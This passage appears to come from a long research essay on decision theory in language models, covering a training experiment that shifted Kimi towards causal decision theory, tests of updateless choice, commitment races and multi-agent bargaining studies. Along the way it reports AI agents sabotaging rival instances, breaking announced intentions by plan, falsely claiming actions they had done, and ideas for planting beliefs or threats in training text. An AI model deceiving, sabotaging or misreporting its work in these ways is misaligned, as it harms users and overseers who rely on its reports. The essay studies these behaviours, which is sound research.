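More surprisingly, Kimi's opinions changed. When asked 1,000 times to name the correct decision theory, it chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, Kimi changed 24 answers from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 in the other direction. One more answer went from agreeing with neither theory to agreeing with CDT. The net shift from EDT to CDT was about 32 percent of the questions where Kimi had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 questions involved a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Seven involved a predictor, 8 involved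 several parties, 3 were about stag hunts (games in which cooperation pays only if others join in), and 3 were abstract.

The researchers asked three more questions that mentioned either the dilemma or LessWrong, the online forum where much of the work on updateless choice first appeared.

| Question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Given that LessWrong users strongly favour one-boxing, do you prefer EDT or CDT? (share answering CDT) | 11.8% | 25.4% |
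| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? (answers of yes) | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in that dilemma? (answers of yes) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last two answers contradict each other, since LessWrong users mostly recommend cooperation and Kimi had that information. Kimi's reasoning on the last question tended to end in agreement with them. Its new position persisted when the topic changed, but not when the question mentioned a community that disagrees.

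The researchers showed only that the effect is possible in a very simple setting, which they designed to make it easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train deployed models on games that so closely mirror a twin prisoner's dilemma. More varied multi-agent training might push towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, although there could be far more of it. Developers might also easily override the effect by training for the attitudes they want. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect is in practice.

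### Would an updateless agent have cooperated?

Defecting against a copy is a poor policy in the games where a lone defector gets 2 points, because both copies follow the policy. They get 1 point each if both always cooperate and nothing if both always defect. An agent using EDT may still defect. Suppose it doesn't know its own probability of cooperating and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After it cooperates, it expects its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3, and after it defects, with probability 1/3. Since a lone cooperator loses 1 point, cooperating is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point, while defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. An evidential reasoner with this prior therefore defects, even though an agent choosing a policy for all its copies would cooperate.

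In the games with a prize of 10, always cooperating isn't the best policy either. If both copies cooperate with probability c, each averages c² + 9c(1 − c) points. This is highest when c is 9/16, at about 2.5 points, compared with 1 for always cooperating. An updateless agent that could randomise would therefore defect nearly half the time in these games, which make up half of the training prompts. It is unclear whether Kimi began with anything like this policy, because its samples are mostly about whether the copies will match each other, not what mixture would be best.

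The researchers suggest that training a model to choose the policy it would want every instance to follow could protect it from their own procedure. With the smaller prize, such a model always cooperates, so the training has no defections to reinforce. If the prize for lone defection rises to 4, the best policy is to cooperate 75 percent of the time. The samples then include defections, and training gradually favours them unless the model has a reliable way to randomise. A random number generator might help.

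Some readers thought a procedure that lowers the model's own average score must be broken. Others replied that it does what the theory predicts, since the final model would outscore the original against the same opponent. Developers who want copies to work together can reward a team's total instead. With the smaller prize, two cooperators earn 2 points between them, a mixed pair earns 1 and two defectors earn 0, so rewarding the total would encourage cooperation. With the prize of 10, a mixed pair earns 9, and the same reward would encourage one copy to exploit the other.

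Another reader proposed evolution strategies, a training method that makes random changes to a model's parameters and keeps the changes that score well. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a driver rescues a stranded hiker only if the driver predicts that the hiker will pay once they reach town. An EDT agent that has reached town refuses to pay, because paying would no longer be evidence of a rescue. Selection among whole models would favour those that pay, because the driver leaves the others in the desert. No one in the discussion reported trying this with a large model.

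### Updateless choice or a familiar answer?

When Kimi did not choose CDT, it mostly chose FDT or updateless decision theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 samples. These answers explicitly endorse theories designed for problems like counterfactual mugging, which the answers in the surveys of Newcomb's problem did not. But the models were also trained on arguments for these theories, so the endorsements might only repeat what enthusiasts wrote.

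Polls of people don't settle the matter, partly because different groups favour different choices. jacktlab cites a 2020 survey in which 31 percent of philosophers favoured one-boxing and 39 percent two-boxing. Among decision theorists, the figures were 20 and 73 percent, so a model that copied the experts should two-box. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, who write a great deal online, 63 percent favoured one-boxing and 7 percent two-boxing. Because of reporting bias, how often an opinion appears in the training text is a poor guide to how many people hold it. Nobody has published a count of the arguments on each side in a pretraining corpus.

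One reader of the Kimi experiment suggests that a model can imitate supporters of many decision theories and picks the one the user seems to want. Few people outside the field have heard of FDT, and those who bring it up usually like it. This explanation fits Kimi's deference when a question mentioned LessWrong. It fits the open-ended question less well, because that question named no theory or community, yet the share of CDT answers still rose after training.

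Training rewarded Kimi only for its moves in games, yet its answers about predictors and abstract questions changed too. This could be evidence that its stated attitudes are connected to its behaviour. But the corpus also links defection with CDT. A model that has learned to defect, and to explain itself with arguments about dominant strategies, may become more likely to produce the usual name for those arguments. That would change its endorsements without giving it a general method of choosing. Stated attitudes can also be entirely disconnected from behaviour, as with Baines and colleagues' dispatcher, which kept endorsing a charter it had mostly stopped following.

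The correlation with ability is some evidence that models are reasoning rather than repeating what they have read, since better models should be better at seeing which arguments work. But they are also better at remembering the literature and at guessing what a questioner wants to hear. A better test would use problems with numbers nobody has used before, because a model can't simply recall the right answers to those.

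### A test with changing odds and stakes

The experimenter would give a model many versions of counterfactual mugging, tell it each time that the coin has landed heads, and ask for $100. If h is the chance of heads, R is the prize and the predictor reads the agent correctly on tails with probability k, the ex ante gain from paying instead of refusing is

(1 − h) × (2k − 1) × R − h × $100

The factor 2k − 1 allows for the predictor's mistakes.

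| Chance of heads | Prize | Predictor's accuracy | Ex ante gain from paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1,000 | 100% | $450 | Pay |
| 0.5 | $150 | 100% | $25 | Pay |
| 0.5 | $80 | 100% | −$10 | Refuse |
| 0.95 | $1,000 | 100% | −$45 | Refuse |
| 0.95 | $2,500 | 100% | $30 | Pay |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | 52% | −$30 | Refuse |

An agent that updates on heads refuses in all six cases, and a model that has only learned that updateless agents pay will pay in all six. An updateless agent pays only in the rows where the gain is positive. The payments should be points that count towards the model's score on a real task, since jacktlab points out that what a model says it would do might not predict what it does. The story should also be unfamiliar, although Kimi quickly identified disguised dilemmas, which suggests that disguise won't always work.

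As a second check, the experimenter could ask for a decision before the toss, after the toss but before the result is known, and after the model learns that it has lost. An updateless agent gives the same answer all three times. An evidential reasoner with the original odds agrees to pay at the first two points and refuses at the third. An updateless agent's choices would therefore change with the odds but not with news of the loss. The experimenter could also test which moment the model treats as time zero by putting the news in the operator's instructions in some trials and in the user's message in others. If the model pays only when the user reports the result, its choices fit a time zero at the start of the conversation.

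A capable model could pass by recognising the problem and applying the formula to the numbers in the prompt. That would show that it can carry out an updateless calculation, but not that it would do so with a prior of its own. For that, the experimenter could replace the coin with a real event, such as whether a particular software release needed an urgent fix, and leave out the probability. The model learns that the fix was needed, which takes the place of heads, and the experimenter raises the prize until it agrees to pay. With a perfect predictor, an updateless agent is indifferent when (1 − h) × R equals h × $100, so the prize at which it switches reveals its prior:

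h = R / (R + $100)

A model that starts paying when the prize reaches $233 is acting on a prior of 0.7, and a threshold of $900 implies a prior of 0.9. The experimenter could compare this implied prior with the probability that the base model or the post-trained model gives to the event when the prompt doesn't reveal the outcome. Agreement over many events would be direct evidence that the model's updateless choices were based on a learned distribution. A model that never pays at any prize would be updating on the outcome, whatever decision theory its written answers favor.

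### Do mistaken attitudes correct themselves?

If a model failed such a test, a more capable successor might not fix the problem. Citing Cooper and colleagues, DiGiovanni writes that attitudes towards decision theory "aren't self-correcting", so the incentives of future AI systems may depend on the attitudes of the AI systems and people that came before them. The claim appears in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems.

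A walker who wrongly expects a dry day gets wet and learns something, but an agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging sees no error to learn from, because both possible outcomes fit its theory. On heads, it keeps its $100, which is a success by its own standard. On tails, it gets nothing, but it doesn't blame its refusal, because by the time it could have refused there was no prize left to win.

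CDT partly corrects itself, since a causal agent has reason to bind itself before a predictor examines it. But it has no reason to start cooperating with distant copies that its change can't affect, so the agent it becomes still differs from an updateless agent and from the agent that an EDT agent would build. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski calls properties "tiling" if they persist when an agent can modify itself, and studies whether versions of updateless decision theory have them. Persistence is desirable in a good decision theory, but it also means that an updateless agent has no internal reason to abandon a bad prior.

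Developers can still intervene from outside, and commercial pressure may lead them to train agents that cooperate with their own copies. Stronger models have also been less sympathetic to CDT so far. Several readers of the Kimi experiment doubted that commercial pressure would produce more than the partial correction a causal agent would choose for itself. One reader considered a tendency towards CDT a safety advantage, because misaligned copies that can't coordinate are less dangerous. Manifund's *acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, a funding proposal for work partly based at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagrees. It argues that the work can't be left to future people with AI assistance, partly because early attitudes might determine later ones.

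Kimi is a small example of how training can change a model's attitude in a way that is hard to detect by asking the model. Before training, its responses never called cooperation with a copy irrational, but afterwards 18 out of 20 did. Developers who asked the trained model to check its own decision theory would therefore probably have heard that the earlier version was mistaken. One reader wondered whether telling Kimi how the training had worked would reverse the change, but the researchers did not report trying this.

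## What would an agent with this prior commit itself to?

If developers build a truly updateless agent and take its prior from a language model, its commitments will depend on what the training text implies about the people and machines it will deal with. Errors in this prior matter most when the other side reacts to the agent's commitments, because the agent then has a reason to commit early, on little evidence.

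### Commitment races

In a commitment race, each party gains by committing first, so it commits before thinking enough. Kokotajlo's online essay *The Commitment Races problem* describes such races between "consequentialists", meaning agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the situation arose. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, since the other can then avoid a crash only by swerving.

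"First" refers to what the agents have learned about each other, not to clock time. An agent that studies its opponent before committing may discover that the opponent has already committed, and if the agent is a coward, it will then yield. Each agent therefore has a reason to stop thinking and commit sooner, even though together they would gain from learning more beforehand.

Updateless choice doesn't end the commitment race, even though news of an opponent's commitment doesn't change an updateless agent's prior. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once. A real agent can't instantly work out everything that follows from its prior, so it has to decide how long to think before fixing its policies, and it again has a reason to commit before its opponents do. *Open-minded updatelessness* adds that the pressure to commit quickly might push early AI systems to become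 updateless before some important possibilities have occurred to them.

The worst outcomes come when both sides commit themselves without knowing what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define a fair share differently, one by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose A and B have $100 to divide, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, so each gets $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, so A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33. If A favours Kalai-Smorodinsky and B favours Nash, A asks for $66.67 and B for $50. Each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they fight. If they had swapped principles, A would have asked for $50 and B for $33.33, leaving $16.67 unclaimed.

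One objection is that capable systems would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to see it. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. But an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might have less reason to care about its reputation. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big.

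An agent with a pretrained prior enters a commitment race less blindly, because it already knows a great deal about human bargaining, probably including essays about commitment races. The agent also uses the prior's probabilities to choose its commitments.

### Chicken with probabilities taken from text

In the earlier game of Chicken, Alice should dare only if fewer than a third of her opponents are stubborn. Suppose her designers set q, her prior probability of a stubborn opponent, to the share of stubborn drivers in written accounts. As with fights and settlements, that share depends on r, the ratio of accounts per stubborn driver to accounts per normal driver.

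| Drivers who are stubborn | r | Share in the text (Alice's q) | Her commitment | Its actual value | Value of the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 21% | Dare | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 10% | 5 | 36% | Swerve | 1 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 25% | Dare | 0.4 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 43% | Swerve | 1 | 1 |

When 10 percent of drivers are stubborn, Alice values daring at only 0.79 and yields, which costs her 2.1 per meeting. When 40 percent are, she values daring at 1.75 and dares, for an expected 0.4 instead of 1. The text misleads her just as much about the 5 and 60 percent cases, but there the error doesn't carry q across the threshold. If p is the true share of stubborn drivers, she dares whenever

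r < (1 − p) / (2p)

The tipping point falls from about 50 when 1 percent are stubborn to 4.5 when 10 percent are and 0.75 when 40 percent are. Over-reporting therefore has to be extreme to mislead her about a very rare type.

Errors in both directions are plausible. A stubborn driver who crashes makes the news, which raises r, but if everyone swerves for him, there may be no written account of his stubbornness, which lowers r. Alice loses at most 3 per meeting by swerving needlessly and can lose up to 6 by daring needlessly, so designers who are unsure of r have some reason to lean towards swerving.

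Using the text figure can still be better than having no estimate. If Alice instead assigned equal probability to the two types, she would always swerve and earn 1 in every row. When 5 percent of drivers are stubborn, that is 2.55 less than she earns using the text figure, but when 40 percent are, it is 0.6 more.

### Would models trained on similar text make compatible commitments?

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that updateless agents with different priors may choose very different policies and fail to coordinate, as A and B did with their different ideas of fairness. The essay finds no convincing argument that superintelligent systems will converge on compatible beliefs. Language-model agents may coordinate more easily because their developers train them on much of the same text. If A and B had both learned from that text that an equal split is fair, they wouldn't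 have fought.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested more than 20 models on tasks in which players must make the same choice without communicating. When people try to pick the same number from 1 to 100, for example, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call these focal points, meaning choices that stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, although they did worse on questions that depended on subtle cultural knowledge. Groups of models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes it led models to an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option on a list whose order had been shuffled.

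Aharon and colleagues also used a bargaining game in which two players must agree on who gets each disk on a board, and both incur a penalty for any disk they dispute. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B played much like a cooperative player who gives each disk to whoever is closest. This result supports the idea that a shared sense of what is natural can help agents settle on the same division.

Chicken is harder because it requires the players to do different things. Suppose both drivers run on the same model, and each prompt refers to "you" and "the other driver". If the model ranks "you dare and the other driver swerves" as the more salient outcome, both copies dare and crash. Aharon and colleagues show that players who rank the possible outcomes by the same measure of salience will settle on one of them, provided there are no ties. But the two copies have to rank the same descriptions. If the prompts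 specified which car was coming from the right, both copies could apply the usual traffic rule and agree on who yields.

Copies that follow the traffic rule would also do better on average than copies that always swerve. Suppose each driver gets 2 when both swerve. Copies that follow the rule get 4 and 1, which averages 2.5 if each is equally likely to have priority.

Similarity between agents can make failures worse when they should be acting differently from one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents on the same model that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

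Models from one family don't always choose alike in Chicken, either. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play each other in five games, with 300 single-round runs per pairing. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96 percent of its rounds of Chicken, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. The two that never dared earned about 87 on a 100-point scale, the highest scores of the ten, and the 8-billion version earned about 70, the lowest. But opponents in these rounds couldn't foresee a model's policy, so a reputation for daring couldn't make them swerve. The results therefore show the losses from daring without the benefit that might lead an updateless agent to commit to it.

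### Learning about AI opponents from human text

Alice may mostly meet other AI systems, but most text about bargaining describes people, and much of the rest describes imaginary machines. People's limited ability to commit affects how they bargain. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts leave gaps and cost money to enforce, while reputation works only among patient parties that can monitor each other accurately. If AI systems can commit more easily, as Kokotajlo expects, stubbornness could be more common among them than among people. Fiction probably exaggerates how stubborn machines are, because stubborn machines make better stories than ones that compromise.

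A defender of the learned prior can reply that real AI agents also learned from human text, so they may bargain much as people do. Anthropic's experiments only partly support this. The company concludes that models have inherited a record of human norms and reputations, but not necessarily the dispositions that this history produced in people.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three instances of the same model, initially unaware of each other, conflicting instructions to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. They soon began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts and running programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Text about the older models would therefore give a poor estimate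 of how stubborn the newer one is, even though Anthropic made all three models.

Other models have been far less willing to yield. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides issued a public signal and privately chose an action that could differ from it. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. If all of Alice's opponents behaved like this, rather than like Kokotajlo's cowards, she should always swerve. But the models were playing national leaders in a military confrontation, so their behaviour may be better evidence of how they play that role than of how they would negotiate over a contract.

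Later training text will contain more reports like these, which should give models a more accurate picture of other AI systems. Reporting bias will still skew that picture, because researchers are more likely to write about sabotage and nuclear escalation than about thousands of routine agreements.

### Text written to change the prior

People can also write text in the hope of influencing future AI systems. In a note in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that begins "For the record, and for AI training data", Kosoy promises that if a future superintelligent AI is at least partly aligned with Kosoy, it will fairly compensate any human or AI who helped bring about outcomes Kosoy favours, unless it already represents the helper's interests. If a model learned and believed this promise, it would give more weight to worlds in which such help earns a reward. An updateless agent with that prior might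 commit itself to helping.

A reader asked whether people who hindered those outcomes would be punished. Kosoy answered that the note did not imply this, but reserved the right to respond to hostile acts. Elsewhere on the same page, Kosoy advises against making threats, meaning attempts to influence people through incentives that those people would do better to commit in advance to ignore. Someone less scrupulous could publish threats in the same way.

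Opponents could also publish false evidence. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 relevant accounts, of which 250 describe a stubborn driver, so Alice dares. An opponent who adds 126 invented accounts of stubborn drivers raises the share to just over a third, and Alice swerves even if the opponent isn't stubborn. With a million accounts and the same initial share, this would take more than 125,000 invented ones. Beliefs about rare subjects are therefore the easiest to shift, and few people have written about how updateless agents respond to predictors or threats.

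In Kokotajlo's sense of "first", anyone whose text reaches the pretraining data moves before an agent whose time zero is the end of pretraining.

This seems difficult in practice. Developers filter their data, and a good text predictor has learned that people bluff, so training it on many boasts may mostly teach it to expect more boasts. Volume is also a problem. Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices with synthetic documents that made up about 1 percent of the training text, or several billion tokens. Few outsiders could publish that much, although instilling a narrower belief might take far less.

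An earlier time zero would give the agent a better defence against published threats. If its prior didn't yet include the threats, the agent could compare a policy of yielding to them with one of ignoring them. Writers who foresaw that it would ignore threats would have little reason to publish any. But the agent's prior would also lack whatever it later learned from honest text.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

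Experiments on existing models give some idea of the bargains they would strike. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer almost nothing. But people offer slightly more than 40 percent on average, and most often half.

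Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models how they would divide sums from $10 to $10,000. They varied whether each side was a human or an AI and repeated each combination about 50 times. They also asked for the smallest share a responder should accept.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (undisclosed) | 7.5% | 0.2% |
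| Gemma 3 (27) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version (32) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Going by these averages, 10 of the 36 possible pairings of proposer and responder would end with both getting nothing. All six models presumably learned from plenty of text in which half is the fair share, so learning from similar text doesn't guarantee that models will agree on a split. It may still make their choices more alike before post-training makes them differ. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite explains the offers above half. The models also differ greatly in size, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of what they learned in pretraining.

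Even a single model's offers varied with the situation. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 offered about 92 percent of $10 when it acted for itself against another AI, but only 20 percent when it advised a person. Designers who wanted to use its prior about bargaining would have to decide which of these situations to ask about.

The smallest acceptable share did not work as a commitment in the experiment, because the proposers never saw it and the responders never had to turn down real money. To see what a binding threshold could achieve, suppose that a fraction s of proposers can predict the responder and offer the least it will accept, while the rest always offer $2 out of $10. A responder that accepts anything gets $2 × (1 − s) on average, plus a trivial amount from the predictors. One that rejects anything below $5 gets $5 × s. Rejecting low offers therefore earns more when s is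 above 2/7, or about 0.29. GPT-5 mini's near-zero threshold would suit a responder that expected few predictors, but we can't tell from the study whether the model chose it for that reason.

### Announcements that bind no one

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do with stated intentions. Groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, took turns announcing what they would do, and then chose their actions in private. They faced no penalty for making an announcement and were not bound by it. The groups used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, alone or mixed, in 126 conditions with 20 trials each.

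The clearest differences came in a game in which five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish gives $5 of enjoyment and costs $2, while an expensive one gives $10 and costs $8. Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If only one person orders the expensive dish, that person gains $6.80 and the others gain $1.80 each.

| Group | Average gain, minority model | Average gain, majority model |
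|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | $0.82 | $2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPT | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Two Llama, three GPT | $4.38 | $1.53 |
| Two Llama, three Claude | $0.64 | $3.34 |

In the table, each single minority agent announced first. Llama did even worse when it announced last, at $0.23 among GPT agents and −$0.10 among Claude agents. Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the models treat announcements. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, as if their words were binding. GPT and Claude treated announcements as non-binding and ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama said. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten.

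This explanation fits groups with a single Llama agent better than the group with two Llamas and three GPTs, where the Llamas came out $2.85 ahead. It also covers only how Llama responded to other agents' announcements. In all-Llama groups, agents broke 98.4 percent of their own announcements in this game, usually by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and averaged $2.99 each.

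No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept every announcement in one game and broke 62 percent in another. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had planned more than 90 percent of the breaches in advance, judging by their written plans. When Claude and GPT played each other, they began by promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish.

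Alice therefore couldn't rely on an announcement to make another driver swerve, and whether it worked might depend on which company's model was driving. The same goes for spoken threats. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) includes a transcript of a three-player game of Chicken in which a model warned a player who had gone straight that the other two would both go straight unless that player promised to give way. The model could still have swerved without that promise.

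None of this shows how models would treat a commitment they could verify, or whether they would keep one that turned out to be against their interests. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of single-round games, is even further from a test of commitment, because models that deviated were breaking promises the researchers had assigned to them.

### Commitments that others can check

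A language-model agent may be unable to keep its promises. In Tang, Shen and colleagues' *Empty Commitments* (2026), users asked for things such as a reminder the next morning. Four open models had no tools or information about their situation, and couldn't run again until the user wrote. In 45.9 percent of their responses, they promised something they couldn't do or falsely reported that they had done it. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 percent. Alice's promise to dare would be just as empty if it disappeared with the conversation and nothing made the next copy of her follow it.

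Programs offer a firmer kind of commitment. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs that played games for them, and each program could read its opponent's code before choosing a move. Submitting a program was nearly irrevocable, since a player couldn't change it until the next round of submissions. In a separate test on 239 programs written by people, the best model predicted with 88 percent accuracy whether each would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner for ten rounds, even after the researchers had removed comments and revealing names.

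A commitment would be worth less if opponents sometimes misread it. If Alice committed to daring, but normal drivers misread this 12 percent of the time and dared too, daring against them would be worth 0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 5, or 2.92, instead of 4. *Conditional Recall* also points out that opponents can't always inspect code completely and that its owner may change it afterwards. If Alice is a neural network, her opponents would have to inspect billions of parameters instead of a short program.

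An agent might also commit itself by contract. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies agents that negotiate their own contracts, in forms ranging from ordinary language to formal terms. Across a range of models, the agents performed poorly when the parties' situations were unequal. A shared preference for equal splits also helps least in those cases.

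## Can an agent replace a bad prior and keep the benefits of commitment?

Alice's threat to dare works only if she will carry it out after seeing the other driver dare. If her estimate of how common stubborn drivers are came from sensational news stories or invented accounts, though, she would do better with a way to back down. But her opponents can take advantage of any way out she gives herself.

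### The trade-off between learning and commitment

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless choice, argues that this trade-off is fundamental. If Alice dares only after seeing the other driver swerve, she never crashes. But a normal driver can then make her swerve by daring, and will do so, leaving her with 1 instead of 4.

According to Soto, the agent would face the same problem if she learned everything first and then decided which information to use. Others could still influence that decision if it depended on what she had learned, and otherwise she would be updateless about whatever she left out.

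Calculating can cause the same problem for an agent as observing. Soto describes a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and pays or asks for money depending on whether the digit is odd or even. An agent that calculates the digit and acts on the answer loses the bargain, although calculating is useful almost everywhere else. One reader suggested that agents should update on their own calculations but not on their observations, so they would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto doubted that anyone could separate the two cleanly, or that every other agent would follow the rule. The separation would be especially hard for a language model, because its training text mixes reports of events with the results of other people's calculations.

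### Open-minded updatelessness

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a limited exception to the rule that an updateless agent never changes its prior. The agent still doesn't update on evidence about possibilities it has already considered. But if it becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of, it works out what prior it should have had at time zero and switches to the best policy still available under that prior. A closed-minded agent keeps its old plan, which may no longer make sense if the agent has discovered a rule that forbids one of the planned actions.

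Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a driver might be stubborn. She expects everyone to swerve for her, so she commits to daring. Then the other driver dares, and she realises that stubborn drivers are possible. If she decides that she should have given them a probability of 0.4, she swerves and gets a payoff of 1. If she settles on 0.2, she still dares and crashes, because she has added the possibility to her prior without updating on what she just saw.

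A normal driver can exploit this by daring if he foresees that Alice would settle on 0.4. His daring makes her think of stubborn drivers, so she swerves. If he had swerved, she would never have thought of them and would have won.

Macé and colleagues therefore define two versions of open-mindedness. The ex ante optimal version always follows the best policy under the revised prior. The unexploitable version does the same unless an opponent could profit by triggering the revision, in which case it keeps the old policy. With a revised probability of 0.4, the two versions behave as follows.

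| Version | Against a normal driver | Against a stubborn driver | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unexploitable | 4 | −5 | 0.4 |

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version, even though opponents can exploit it. It does 3 worse against each normal driver but 6 better against each stubborn one, and at these odds the gain outweighs the loss. They think the unexploitable version puts too much weight on not being exploited. If the right probability were 0.9, Alice would average −4.1 by refusing to be exploited. They allow that an open-minded agent might sometimes choose to become closed-minded, for instance if opponents found a fixed policy easier to predict and so took it more seriously.

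In the comments, Kokotajlo objects that this doesn't end commitment races, because agents will race to do outrageous things, knowing that others will then revise their priors and give in. Someone could threaten an open-minded agent because the threat will make it aware of people who carry out threats. A co-author of the essay replies that opponents can gain only by telling the agent about possibilities it would have wanted to know about anyway. If Alice had known about stubborn drivers all along, she would have swerved too, and normal drivers would have taken advantage of that.

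The reply works if Alice revises her prior well, but a dramatic threat could lead her to overestimate how common such threats are. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule for revising priors, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same when a new possibility appears. It doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, which Alice needs to know.

Open-mindedness may also do little to help a language model, which has probably already read about stubborn drivers. The model is more likely to assign a bad probability to a possibility it already knows, and seeing a driver dare gives it no new possibility to add. Macé and colleagues suggest extending their approach to agents that discover better principles for setting priors. Alice could then, for example, revise her estimate after learning about reporting bias. It is also unclear what a language model is aware of,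 because it may discuss a second predictor sensibly when asked but never mention one when it scores policies.

### Eventual Learning

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers a more thorough change. In its main example, a predictor tosses a coin once and then returns every week forever. If the coin landed heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 each week. If it landed tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, each week's bargain has an expected value of $4,950, so an updateless agent keeps paying on heads. Demski expects many people who would pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth.

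Under Demski's Eventual Learning condition, the agent updates on all its evidence eventually, but after a delay. At time t, it chooses the best policy under the beliefs it would have had if it had updated on everything up to time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Suppose the agent lags a year behind. It pays for the first 52 weeks, then updates on heads and stops. Before the toss, the expected value of paying in those weeks is 52 × $4,950, or $257,400. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, the agent would always pay, because it would not yet have updated on the latest toss. The agent would also stop taking the lizards into account after a year on Earth.

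A lag protects only bargains settled within it. If a predictor waited 13 months before asking for the money, the agent would refuse, so the predictor would have no reason to pay it on tails. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show how badly an updateless agent can fail to learn, and doesn't insist on it as a requirement of rationality.

### Which prior do we endorse?

Demski's case for changing the prior rests on uncertainty about which prior is right. The essay's imaginary critic wants to give an AI exactly the prior that people have. Demski asks what the AI should do if its designers have narrowed that prior down to two candidates and the AI can later tell which is correct. Even the critic agrees that the AI should update on the answer.

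Suppose one candidate prior gives no probability to Lizard World, where refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging earns $1 million, and the other gives it 1 percent. An AI that splits its belief evenly between the two gives Lizard World half a percent, which makes refusing worth $5,000 and paying worth about $448. If the AI never updates on which candidate is correct, it will keep refusing even after it learns that people give Lizard World no probability. Demski argues that people are in the same position as this AI, since they are still working out which prior they would endorse.

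The critic's main objection is that an agent that updates loses dynamic consistency, meaning that it no longer carries out the plans it made earlier. An agent that foresees this has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either, and that one with a broad and ignorant prior probably wouldn't.

The first half of that reply is now out of date. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport proved that an agent choosing a whole policy in a fair environment never strictly prefers one that involves modifying itself. An environment is fair if the agent's utility depends only on what it outwardly does, not on how it came to do it. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same behavior without it. The two have the same expected utility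 in a fair environment, so the self-modification can't be an improvement.

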